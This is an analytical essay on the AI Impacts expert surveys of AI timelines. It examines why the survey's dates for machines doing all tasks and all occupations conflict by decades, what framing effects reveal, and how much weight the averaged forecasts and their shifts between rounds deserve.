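# What contradictory milestone dates imply for the evidential weight of AI timeline surveys

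## The surveys and the dates that contradict each other

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who publish at the leading artificial intelligence conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI, has run it since 2016. Its best-known questions are about when machines will outperform people at everything, which AI Impacts describes to respondents in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means roughly that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

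*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the combined answers in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every job, yet the researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first. Critics conclude that the surveys carry little information about when advanced AI will arrive. Defenders think the median answer is still informative. Who is right depends partly on exactly what AI Impacts asked and how it turned the answers into dates.

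### The two definitions

The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The FAOL question starts with a single occupation, which is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable".

Both sets of respondents were also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. So neither date is a forecast of when employers will replace workers. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the instruction respondents read.

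The argument that HLMI implies FAOL runs as follows.

1. Suppose that HLMI exists. Then for every task there are machines that can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Take any occupation, say surgeon. A surgeon's work is either one complex task or a collection of smaller ones (reading scans, deciding whether to operate, operating), plus the further task of fitting these together.
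3. By step 1, machines can do all of this better and more cheaply than a human surgeon. So the occupation of surgeon is fully automatable.
4. Nothing in the argument depended on choosing surgeons. So every occupation is fully automatable, which is FAOL.

If this is right, FAOL cannot come later than HLMI. It could come earlier, since there may be tasks that belong to nobody's job and that machines master last. The same point holds for probabilities. Every possible future in which HLMI arrives by some year *t* is also a future in which FAOL has arrived by *t*, and therefore

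P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*) for every year *t*.

FAOL should therefore reach a 50% chance no later than HLMI does. Milestones related in this way are *nested*, and a pair of forecasts that breaks this inequality is an *ordering violation*.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which someone could reject by holding that an occupation is more than its tasks. Grace and colleagues write that reaching HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close". The survey's wording favours the stronger reading, that HLMI implies FAOL, because the FAOL definition requires that "machines could be built to carry out the task", where "the task" is the occupation. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" and mention several ways in which respondents may have understood the two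 questions differently. Still, even the weaker reading, that HLMI only means FAOL is close, is hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years.

### How AI Impacts collected and combined the answers

The survey has had four rounds, with 352 researchers responding in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents in the 2024 round. The questions have stayed almost identical, and the 2023 round is a good example of the method.

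AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. After a small pilot that compared paid with unpaid invitations, the team offered everyone $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to opt in or out.

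With a response rate of 15%, the people who replied may differ from those who did not, which is a reason for some caution about either date taken alone. But this does not help explain the gap between the dates, because the people who dated HLMI and the people who dated FAOL came from the same pool of respondents. Dropout does not explain the gap either, since 95% of respondents finished the survey and over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

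To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent only some of the questions, and no one dated both HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Besides the definitions, the questions differed in two ways. Only the HLMI respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Only the FAOL respondents, before they reached the main question, dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Either difference might account for part of the gap.

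Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A person might say, for example, that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 80. The team then did three things with the answers:

- It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers fix its shape. Because there are three points and only two numbers, the curve usually passes near the points and not exactly through all of them.
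- It averaged the curves of everyone who had answered the question. If *F*₁(*t*), …, *F*ₙ(*t*) are the individual curves, the aggregate is *F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.
- It read off the year in which the aggregate crosses 50%.

So "2047" is the year by which the average probability reaches one half, which may differ from the year that the middle respondent gave. The method also assumes that every milestone will eventually arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. If a respondent thinks a milestone may never arrive, the curve can represent that view only as a very late date.

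### A contradiction between groups

None of the 2,488 respondents dated both milestones, so the data do not directly show that any individual held contradictory views.

Random assignment does allow an inference about the respondents as a group. If every respondent, asked about either milestone, would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for each year, then the average FAOL curve would have been on or above the average HLMI curve, apart from sampling noise and small fitting errors, because averaging preserves that order. The FAOL curve is far below the HLMI curve. It reaches 10% in 2037 but doesn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years after the HLMI curve does. With groups of 1,714 and 774, chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large.

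The gap between the two averages also implies a minimum number of respondents whose answers would break the rule, because no single respondent can widen the gap by more than his or her own share of the total. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the HLMI curve stood at 50% in some year and the FAOL curve at 20%. Then at least 30% of respondents would have to be people whose answers to the two questions would break the rule. This minimum applies to the answers people give to each question when they have not seen the other. Someone who saw both on one page might well notice the problem and adjust one of the answers, but the survey doesn't show which one.

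The first serious weakness Grace lists in the AI Impacts survey FAQ is that predictions are "often inconsistent across different question framings". Grace explains that the team kept using several versions of its questions after early rounds showed that the version affected the answers. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations.

### The dates since 2016

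The gap is not peculiar to 2023. Grace and colleagues give these years for a 50% chance in the first three rounds:

| Round | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Some of these figures vary a little with the source. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year. The choice of summary matters more for FAOL in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, tabulates median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median 50% date was therefore about 2116, twenty years before the aggregate date in the table above. The difference is unsurprising because the aggregate is an average of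 curves and also includes people who answered in a different format.

The 2016 medians also show the violation. The median probability of full automation of labor by 2066 was 10%, but the aggregate forecast for HLMI in the same round had already passed 50% by 2061. A median of raw answers and an average of fitted curves are not strictly comparable, but the choice of statistic seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

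From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. One would not expect this if the two questions were noisy readings of a single event, though the early rounds were much smaller, so some of the difference may be chance. From 2022 to 2023, both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Both shifts were statistically significant among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years (*p* = .0001 for HLMI and *p* = .0052 for FAOL). The 2023 round added four publication venues, but these do not seem to explain the shifts, because respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the full sample.

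The gap also depends on which probability is compared. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. That ten-year gap is still a violation, but it is much smaller than the 69-year gap at 50%. The two groups disagreed less about how soon full automation might come than about when it becomes more likely than not.

The 2023 data also contain a third estimate, based on respondents' experience of their own fields. They said what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and Grace and colleagues projected the remainder at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. I would not put much weight on this as evidence that the FAOL answer is the one out of line, because human-level performance in one area is an easier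 target than outperforming people at everything and should come sooner on any view.

Public discussion mostly features the HLMI date. When Grace (2022) announced that year's headline forecast of 37 years in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she noted that it was "biasedly not including data from" the FAOL question, which had drawn much later estimates in 2016. A reader who knows only the headline number cannot tell that a very similar question, put to similar people, produced a date many decades later. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later AI Impacts analysis, pools the answers to both questions.

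The fourth round took place in 2024. At the end of October 2025 AI Impacts still listed its results as "coming soon", but it has since published them under a title describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Earlier dates do not by themselves remove the contradiction. Both dates fell sharply between 2022 and 2023, and they were still 69 years apart afterwards. The gap would close only if the FAOL date fell by 69 years more than the HLMI date.

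### One milestone, two wordings

The survey contains another inconsistency, unrelated to tasks and occupations. AI Impacts words every question about dates in two ways and gives each version to a random half of the respondents. In the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents see a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and estimate the number of years until the milestone is that likely. In the fixed-years wording, they see a number of years and estimate the probability that the milestone arrives within that time. The years are usually 10, 20 and 50, although AI Impacts lists 10, 20 and 40 for the HLMI question. Each respondent sees only one wording throughout the survey.

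The wording should make no difference to someone with a settled opinion. A person who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 20 years, because both answers come from the same probability curve.

In 2023, however, the fixed-probabilities respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while the fixed-years respondents put it at 2057. Fixed-years answers were also later in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 17-year gap in 2023 is larger than a difference Grace and colleagues found by background, where respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

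A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter. This is a clearer case of one than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both versions of the question define the milestone the same way, so nobody can attribute the difference to respondents having different events in mind. The effect is also smaller. The wording doubles the waiting time for HLMI, whereas asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) nearly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93.

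Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, and they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 therefore depends on that weighting as well as on what the surveyed researchers believe. The shift since 2022 depends less on the wording, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years for both wordings combined.

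## The case that the surveys carry little information

Critics of the surveys stress different things, but their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The HLMI and FAOL questions are nearly equivalent, and if they differ, FAOL should come first. Someone who thinks that respondents had two different events in mind will reject this premise.
2. Researchers' answers to the two questions are about 70 years apart, in the wrong order. Neither side disputes this.
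3. So the answers reflect the wording and setting of the question more than any settled belief about AI. One can accept the gap and still resist this inference, because a person may have a real but vague belief that wording pushes up or down.
4. Answers that mostly reflect wording are weak evidence about AI. Defenders of the median object here that individual errors may cancel out in a large group, and that inconsistent forecasters may still be fairly accurate.

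The conclusion is that the survey dates are weak evidence about AI timelines. The critics differ a good deal about how weak.

### Looking for a reading that fits both dates

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, wrote about the 2016 results in *Do AI Experts Exist?* (2017). He first tried to explain how machines could do every task better than people for 75 years and still be unable to do every job. He considered jobs that consist mostly of having status, such as queen of England, and jobs that the law protects, such as pumping gas in New Jersey, but he doubted that machine learning researchers had these in mind. The 2023 instructions also rule them out. He then considered whether people had read the FAOL question as being about actually replacing workers, but the more he compared the two definitions, the more this explanation felt to him like "wishful thinking".

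He also noticed that, judging by a chart in the 2016 paper, respondents saw a 50% chance that machines could do the job of AI researcher in about 88 years, but expected machines to manage every task in 45. Respondents picturing the hardest of thousands of occupations to automate could explain a late FAOL date, but not a late date for a single named job, all of whose tasks fall under HLMI. The contradiction seems to arise as soon as people think about occupations at all.

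McCluskey suspected that researchers tell funders and voters what they want to hear. Funders want AI to solve problems within a researcher's career, and voters want to keep their jobs until they retire. He acknowledged that this doesn't easily explain why experienced researchers, who have less of their careers left, expected human-level AI later than new ones did.

The contradiction changed McCluskey's mind only a little. His 90% interval for human-level AI had been something like 10 to 300 years, and he widened it to maybe 8 to 400. The upper limit went from 30 times the lower limit to 50 times, while the midpoint on a ratio scale hardly moved, from about 55 years to 57. So he became less sure of any date but didn't expect AI noticeably sooner or later. He adds in a footnote that the new figures count years as the fastest emulated human minds would experience them, so the upper limit is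 probably far below 400 calendar years.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), suggests that the answers of hundreds of experts depended so much on wording because many of them had no answer until someone asked. He compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Presumably everyone knew that both words referred to the same group, so the difference came from people without firm convictions, who took a cue from the word. Many of the surveyed researchers work on things like computer vision or factory robots, and Alexander thinks they may never have considered human-level AI in the survey's terms.

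Alexander also suggests that the numbers may come from something like Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest listeners, and late enough that nobody will ask which current line of research will get there. Alexander admits that the answers of 45 and 122 years in the 2016 survey do not fit Platt's Law, but he thinks respondents may still pick a distance that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date.

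One can test this by comparing survey rounds. If people have a date in mind, it should stay the same between 2016 and 2022, barring news, but if they have a distance in mind, the date should slip by six years. Across 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay, Alexander found a median slip of three years, halfway between the two. This is decent evidence that a sense of distance partly shapes the answers about narrow milestones.

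Over the same six years, the headline HLMI date hardly moved, while the headline FAOL date slipped by far more than six years. If researchers reached for a standard number of years, both dates would have slipped by about six. The idea that they form their opinions on the spot therefore seems better supported.

Alexander scored the surveys' narrower predictions and found many of them poor, but he still argues, tentatively, that forecasts like these are better than no information.

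### What the surveys' lead author concluded

Grace was blunter in a 2018 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *How well can we actually predict the future?*, where she compared ways of working out when AI will arrive. She said "we should weight that one down a lot", referring to the method of asking experts. People sometimes quote this in online arguments about AI timelines as her takeaway from the 2016 paper. It had once seemed plausible to her that AI researchers' opinions were a decent guide, but she thought the survey had "pretty much demonstrated that that's not the case". She called asking them directly "probably pretty uninformative" and their answers "a small amount of evidence". She found it more promising to collect facts about things like the price of computing.

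Grace also explained that the researchers disagreed so widely that any given one of them was probably wrong. Their average might still have been good, as it can be when people's guesses about the number of jellybeans in a jar vary widely, but before the survey she thought it unclear whether averaging would work for the timing of AI.

Averaging removes *independent error*, which differs from one respondent to the next. It does not reduce *shared error*, which is common to everyone who answers the same question. The 2023 dates allow a rough lower bound on the shared error. Let *h* and *f* be the years in which a well-informed and consistent forecaster would have put a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL. If HLMI implies FAOL, then *f* cannot be later than *h*, and it follows that

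|2047 − *h*| + |2116 − *f*| ≥ 69.

So at least one of the two published dates is off by 34.5 years or more, and surveying more people in the same way would not have helped. The inequality does not show which date is off, though. The HLMI date could be exactly right, with all of the error in the FAOL date.

Grace's impressions of the respondents fit Alexander's account fairly well. She told Wiblin and Harris that the respondents were probably "barely giving it any thought", since the team had aimed for a survey of about 12 minutes in total. But she also recalled that more of them than she would have guessed said they had thought about the question before. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 only 10.3% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. That question was about impacts, not dates, so it is only a rough guide to how many had considered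 timelines.

She also guessed, without much confidence, that the fixed-years wording produces later dates because people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. Respondents who are given a year can attach a low probability to it, but those who are given a high probability have to name a year for it. If she is right, part of every published date comes from an answering habit unrelated to AI.

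Grace made one exception, for the case where advanced AI is very close. She would then expect respondents to agree that it was coming very soon, however the team put the question. She therefore took the distant dates given in 2016 as some evidence against advanced AI arriving within the next decade or so. Even someone who ignores the exact years could thus make limited use of the surveys as a warning.

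Grace is milder in her later writing but does not retract any of this. She and her colleagues warn that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", and in the survey FAQ she calls the forecasts "rough estimates" that often need more dedicated analysis.

Critics have also complained that the 2016 paper made the contradiction easy to miss. Its abstract gives the 45 years for all tasks and the 120 years for all jobs in one sentence, without indicating that they conflict, and the same sentence then moves on to a difference between Asian and North American respondents. A hurried reader will probably take the two figures for separate findings. The introduction describes the predictions of AI experts as "crucial additional information", which differs sharply from what Grace said in the interview a year later. McCluskey also objected that the abstract rounds 122 years down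 to 120, but the rounding barely changes the gap. The complaint that the contradiction is easy to miss applies much less to the 2023 paper, where Grace and colleagues call the gap "surprising" and discuss it under its own heading.

### Surveys that use only one wording

AI Impacts asked about both tasks and occupations, and the later date for occupations casts doubt on its HLMI forecast. If it had asked only about tasks, this conflict would not have appeared. A survey with only one wording may look consistent merely because nobody checked whether another wording would produce a different date.

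Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, makes this argument about another project. The panel is a series of surveys of experts and skilled forecasters about AI progress. In one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predict what share of panelists will then choose each scenario as the best match. Yarrow thought that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, and that offering nothing slower might anchor people's answers.

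Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the answers gave no sign that respondents saw the slow scenario as a very high bar. If they had, they should have given it a much higher probability than the average expert's 28%. The average expert put 23% on the rapid scenario.

Yarrow answered that a defender could explain away any result this way. If respondents had put 95% on the slow scenario, the defender could have said that they had seen through the framing. Researchers can only find out how a question's wording affects the answers by comparing it with another wording, just as a drug trial needs a control group.

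Connacher, an author of the panel's report, agreed that framing matters and is "always at play everywhere". But the panel asks many kinds of question, so its findings do not rest on this one, and the institute was already testing the effects of wording. Connacher added that a noisy measurement can still contain signal, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether automating all tasks means automating all occupations. Some respondents held the opposite view to Yarrow's, that the slow scenario had already come about.

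Yarrow seems right that only a comparison can reveal a framing effect, but the argument gives no reason to assume that every untested question has a large one. AI Impacts has also tested several wordings of its questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The four versions in 2023 had fairly close medians, 5% for three and 10% for the other.

By this argument, other surveys are not more trustworthy than ESPAI just because they contain no contradiction. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that earlier surveys had basically always asked about tasks and used the fixed-probabilities wording. That combination gives the earliest dates of the four that AI Impacts tried. A survey of that kind run in 2023 would have reported something near 2040 and contained no contradiction.

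Yarrow illustrates how large these effects can get with a 2023 survey on existential risk by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. When the researchers asked lay respondents for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, the median estimate was 5%. When they asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000.

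This shows that the format of a question can affect answers more than people's beliefs do, but it is a poor guide to the size of the problem for AI timelines. Connacher objected that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities more than the effect of framing in general. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely would have to write a percentage with a long string of zeros, and many people probably write a small whole number instead. The HLMI and FAOL dates depend mostly on probabilities near 50%, where this difficulty hardly arises. The result is more worrying for the extinction estimates in ESPAI, because the question versions that AI Impacts compared differ in the outcome and time span they describe, not in their number format.

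### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts at all

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that, unlike the criticisms so far, would stand even if the HLMI and FAOL dates agreed. It argues that it is a mistake to treat AI researchers as people with "privileged access" to the future, and that the "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" of the 2023 survey reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain their opinions are. It draws on work in the sociology of technology, where researchers expect those closest to a technology to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If so, a survey that requires numerical answers may hide how unsettled the matter is, which is what insiders know best.

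This seems only partly fair to ESPAI. Each respondent's three answers record some of their uncertainty, and Grace and colleagues plot a sample of individual forecasts to show how widely they vary. The doubt about expertise is harder to answer. Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone can do AI research, but that skill doesn't obviously extend to dating milestones decades away. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", though they still regard the predictions as one important piece of evidence.

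O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked about attitudes, priorities and worries, and let people describe their greatest worry in their own words. This avoids false precision, but without a date it cannot replace a forecast for someone who needs one to plan. The closest they came to asking for a forecast was asking whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. They deliberately left the term undefined and used a single wording, so nobody knows how much the 51% would have changed if they had asked about "all tasks" or "all occupations" instead.

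## The case that the median answer is still informative

Someone who accepts that the HLMI and FAOL dates conflict can still defend the surveys. The boldest defence is that the average of hundreds of guesses may be close to the truth even if most of the guesses are poor. A more cautious defence sets the dates aside and relies only on how they change between survey rounds. Others claim only that many researchers take early dates seriously, or that the survey records what researchers believe, whether or not they are right. The more cautious claims are easier to defend but less useful to anyone who needs a date.

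### Averaging many guesses

Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, point out that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of the individual predictions cannot be, as is the case here.

To see why, suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is *θ*. Person *i* answers *θ* + *b* + *eᵢ*, where *b* is the error they all share and *eᵢ* is that person's own error. The individual errors are independent, with mean zero and variance *σ*². The average answer is then *θ* + *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the individual errors, and its squared error is

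(*b* + *ē*)² = *b*² + 2*bē* + *ē*².

In expectation the middle term vanishes, because *ē* is zero on average. The last term becomes *σ*²/*n*, because averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. Therefore

expected squared error = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

If respondents share an error of 20 years and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 60 years (both figures are invented), a single respondent will typically be off by √(400 + 3,600), or about 63 years. The average of 100 respondents will be off by about 21 years, and the average of 1,714 by about 20. Nearly all the benefit of averaging therefore comes from the first 100 respondents.

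AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of years, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Respondents who answer "never" would dominate an average of years (the team entered such answers in 2023 as 100 million years), but a probability lies between 0 and 1, so no one of *n* respondents can move the average by more than 1/*n*. Numbers between 0 and 1 also have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of the 2023 HLMI curve is at most 0.5/√1,714, or about 1.2 percentage points, in any year. For the FAOL curve, the limit is about 1.8 points.

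So defenders are right that disagreement among respondents is not a serious objection to the average, but disagreement between the two questions is a serious one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by Benjamin Todd, puts a 25% chance of HLMI at about 2032. By 2037 the HLMI curve must be at 25% or higher, while the FAOL curve is at 10%. A gap of 15 points is about seven times the largest standard error the difference could have with these sample sizes. If HLMI implies FAOL, the correct probability for FAOL is at least as high as the correct one for HLMI, so the error shared within one group must differ from the error shared within the other by at least 15 points. The gap does not show how large each error is, but a bigger sample would not have removed either.

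Grace and colleagues concede this, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording have large effects, then "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". They leave open how informative the aggregates are, and advise combining them with other noisy methods, such as extrapolating trends and looking at similar past events. They still think researchers are among the people best placed to guess, because they are familiar with the technology. This may be true, but it is a different argument from the one about averaging.

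A defender could also average across wordings, which should cancel some of the error that respondents to any one question share if some wordings push answers later and others push them earlier. This is a reason to give the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers equal weight, and a reason for the pooled forecast that Tom Adamczewski made for AI Impacts. But the sample size is now the number of wordings, and there are only two definitions and two answer formats. Nobody drew them at random from all the ways of asking, so there is no particular reason to expect their errors to cancel.

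Averaging across wordings would also leave any error that all the wordings share, and there is some evidence of such errors in forecasts about AI. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the 2024 round expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Todd found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events), the general public and he himself had also mostly expected slower progress. Averaging could not have corrected the mathematics forecast, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. But that forecast was an extreme case. Most forecasters correctly expected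 little effect on GDP and employment by now, so the HLMI date is not necessarily too late by a similar amount.

### Changes between rounds

If the shared error *b* stays the same from one survey to the next, subtracting one date from the other removes it. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight. Grace counts the ability to report changes accurately among the survey's strengths, because the questions have hardly changed.

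The 2023 shift (13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL) came after the launch of ChatGPT and looks real. Grace and colleagues also compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers, among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years. By that measure, HLMI moved 12.5 years closer (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and FAOL 37.5 years closer (13 to 62). Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier, although the average shift across all 32 was only one year.

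AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, but they explain little of the shift, since respondents from them differed from the rest by only about three months on HLMI and a little over six years on FAOL. Even if that whole difference had pulled the FAOL date forward, more than 40 years of the shift would remain. The team also changed how it handled answers of "never", replacing them with the latest year anyone else gave in 2022 and with 100 million years in 2023. This change could only have made the 2023 dates later, and Grace and colleagues report that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis.

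The two waits shrank by nearly the same proportion, although one date moved by 13 years and the other by 48. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, or 35%. If both questions are about roughly the same event, the same news should move both dates by about the same number of years. But the shifts would be proportional instead if asking about occupations multiplied whatever wait people had in mind by a constant, here between 3.7 and 3.9. This is fairly good evidence that the answers to both questions contain some common belief that responds to events.

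The pattern does not hold for the earlier period. Between 2016 and 2022 the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 38, but the wait for FAOL rose from 120 to 142, so the multiplier went from 2.7 to 3.7. Either the effect of the wording changed or the FAOL dates are very noisy. Noise is plausible, because only 97 people answered on FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The confidence interval for the later FAOL shift was almost 50 years wide, even though AI Impacts had larger groups by then. But this explanation also weakens the defender's case, because if chance can move the FAOL date by 28 years, only very large shifts in it are informative.

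The trend since 2016 also depends on which probability one looks at:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2023, both 50% dates moved earlier, by 14 and 20 years, while both 10% dates moved slightly later. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016 also moved later. So the argument from changes works for the shift from 2022 to 2023, when all four dates and most of the task forecasts moved earlier, but it does not support the claim that researchers steadily came to expect AI sooner over the whole period.

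Even a real shift in opinion might be an overreaction to publicity, but in one case that is easy to check, the researchers shifted too little. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and in 2023 they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps already do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. One task is weak evidence, but the result fits what Todd found for forecasts of AI capabilities more generally.

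A planner who trusts the shift in the median answer but not its level might take the 2023 results as a reason to move their own estimate earlier than 2060, but couldn't tell from them how far. If the planner has already revised the estimate because of ChatGPT, they have already accounted for much of the shift. The survey then adds only what researchers could see in the same events that the planner could not.

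### How many researchers take early dates seriously

Todd does not rely on the dates either. He is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers, partly because some of their predictions had already proved wrong and partly because research and forecasting are different skills. The FAOL answers puzzle him because he sees occupations as "just bundles of tasks". He wonders whether respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines became better at everything, or whether they just weren't thinking carefully.

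He does conclude from the survey that, as of 2023, "a significant fraction" of researchers thought something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, was a realistic near-term possibility. He compares this to an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say will not. A sensible passenger would not treat that disagreement as a reason to board.

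This claim needs much less from the data than a date does, and one can check how much of it survives the FAOL answers. Suppose that the average probability is *m*, and that a share *q* of respondents gave a probability of at least *p*. Those respondents gave at most 100% and everyone else gave less than *p*, so *m* cannot exceed *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. Rearranging gives

*q* ≥ (*m* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

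With an average of 25% for HLMI by about 2032, at least one respondent in six must have given it a 10% chance or more by then, and the true share is probably much higher. For FAOL the average was 10% by 2037, so the share who gave it a 10% chance or more by that year could in principle be tiny. The average guarantees only that about one in twenty gave it at least 5%. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could count the actual shares.

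One of the single-job questions gives Todd more support. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2033, and 10% by 2043. So about half of the people who answered that question thought there was at least a 1 in 20 chance of it within ten years. Automating this job is easier than automating every occupation, but an AI that could do it would surely count as something like AGI for many purposes. The answers also show that respondents still give early dates some probability when asked about jobs.

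Todd's claim therefore still works as a reply to people who are confident that advanced AI is far off. Even the FAOL respondents, whose median date was in the next century, gave it on average a 10% chance within 14 years. The claim is weaker as a count of worried experts, because the number depends heavily on the question. The airplane comparison relies on the figure staying at 30% even if the engineers had been asked about the plane's parts instead of the plane. It is also persuasive partly because missing a flight is a small loss. Serious measures against AI risk may involve large losses, and then it matters whether the worried share is 30% or 5%, and how worried those experts are.

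Todd's overall conclusion is cautious enough to be compatible with this. He thinks expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon, and he also draws on forecasts from company leaders, the forecasting site Metaculus and two groups of superforecasters.

### Opinion without a forecast

One could defend ESPAI as a measurement of what AI researchers think, even if their forecasts are wrong, just as an election poll can be good even if the voters are wrong about the economy. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses even if these are "probably not a reliable forecast". The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it threatening humanity's existence, and the survey shows that this is false. The second is that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it has to guess the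 size of the benefits and harms anyway. Grace thinks that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide.

Only the first of these is about measuring opinion. The second requires the researchers' guesses to be at least somewhat accurate, so it is open to the same doubts about shared error as the averaging argument.

The survey records opinion well on some subjects. In 2023 about 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. Half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models, and it made no detectable difference to their answers (*p* = .56). Respondents seem to have a view on this that doesn't change with small differences in wording, and the medians for outcomes as bad as extinction are also fairly stable.

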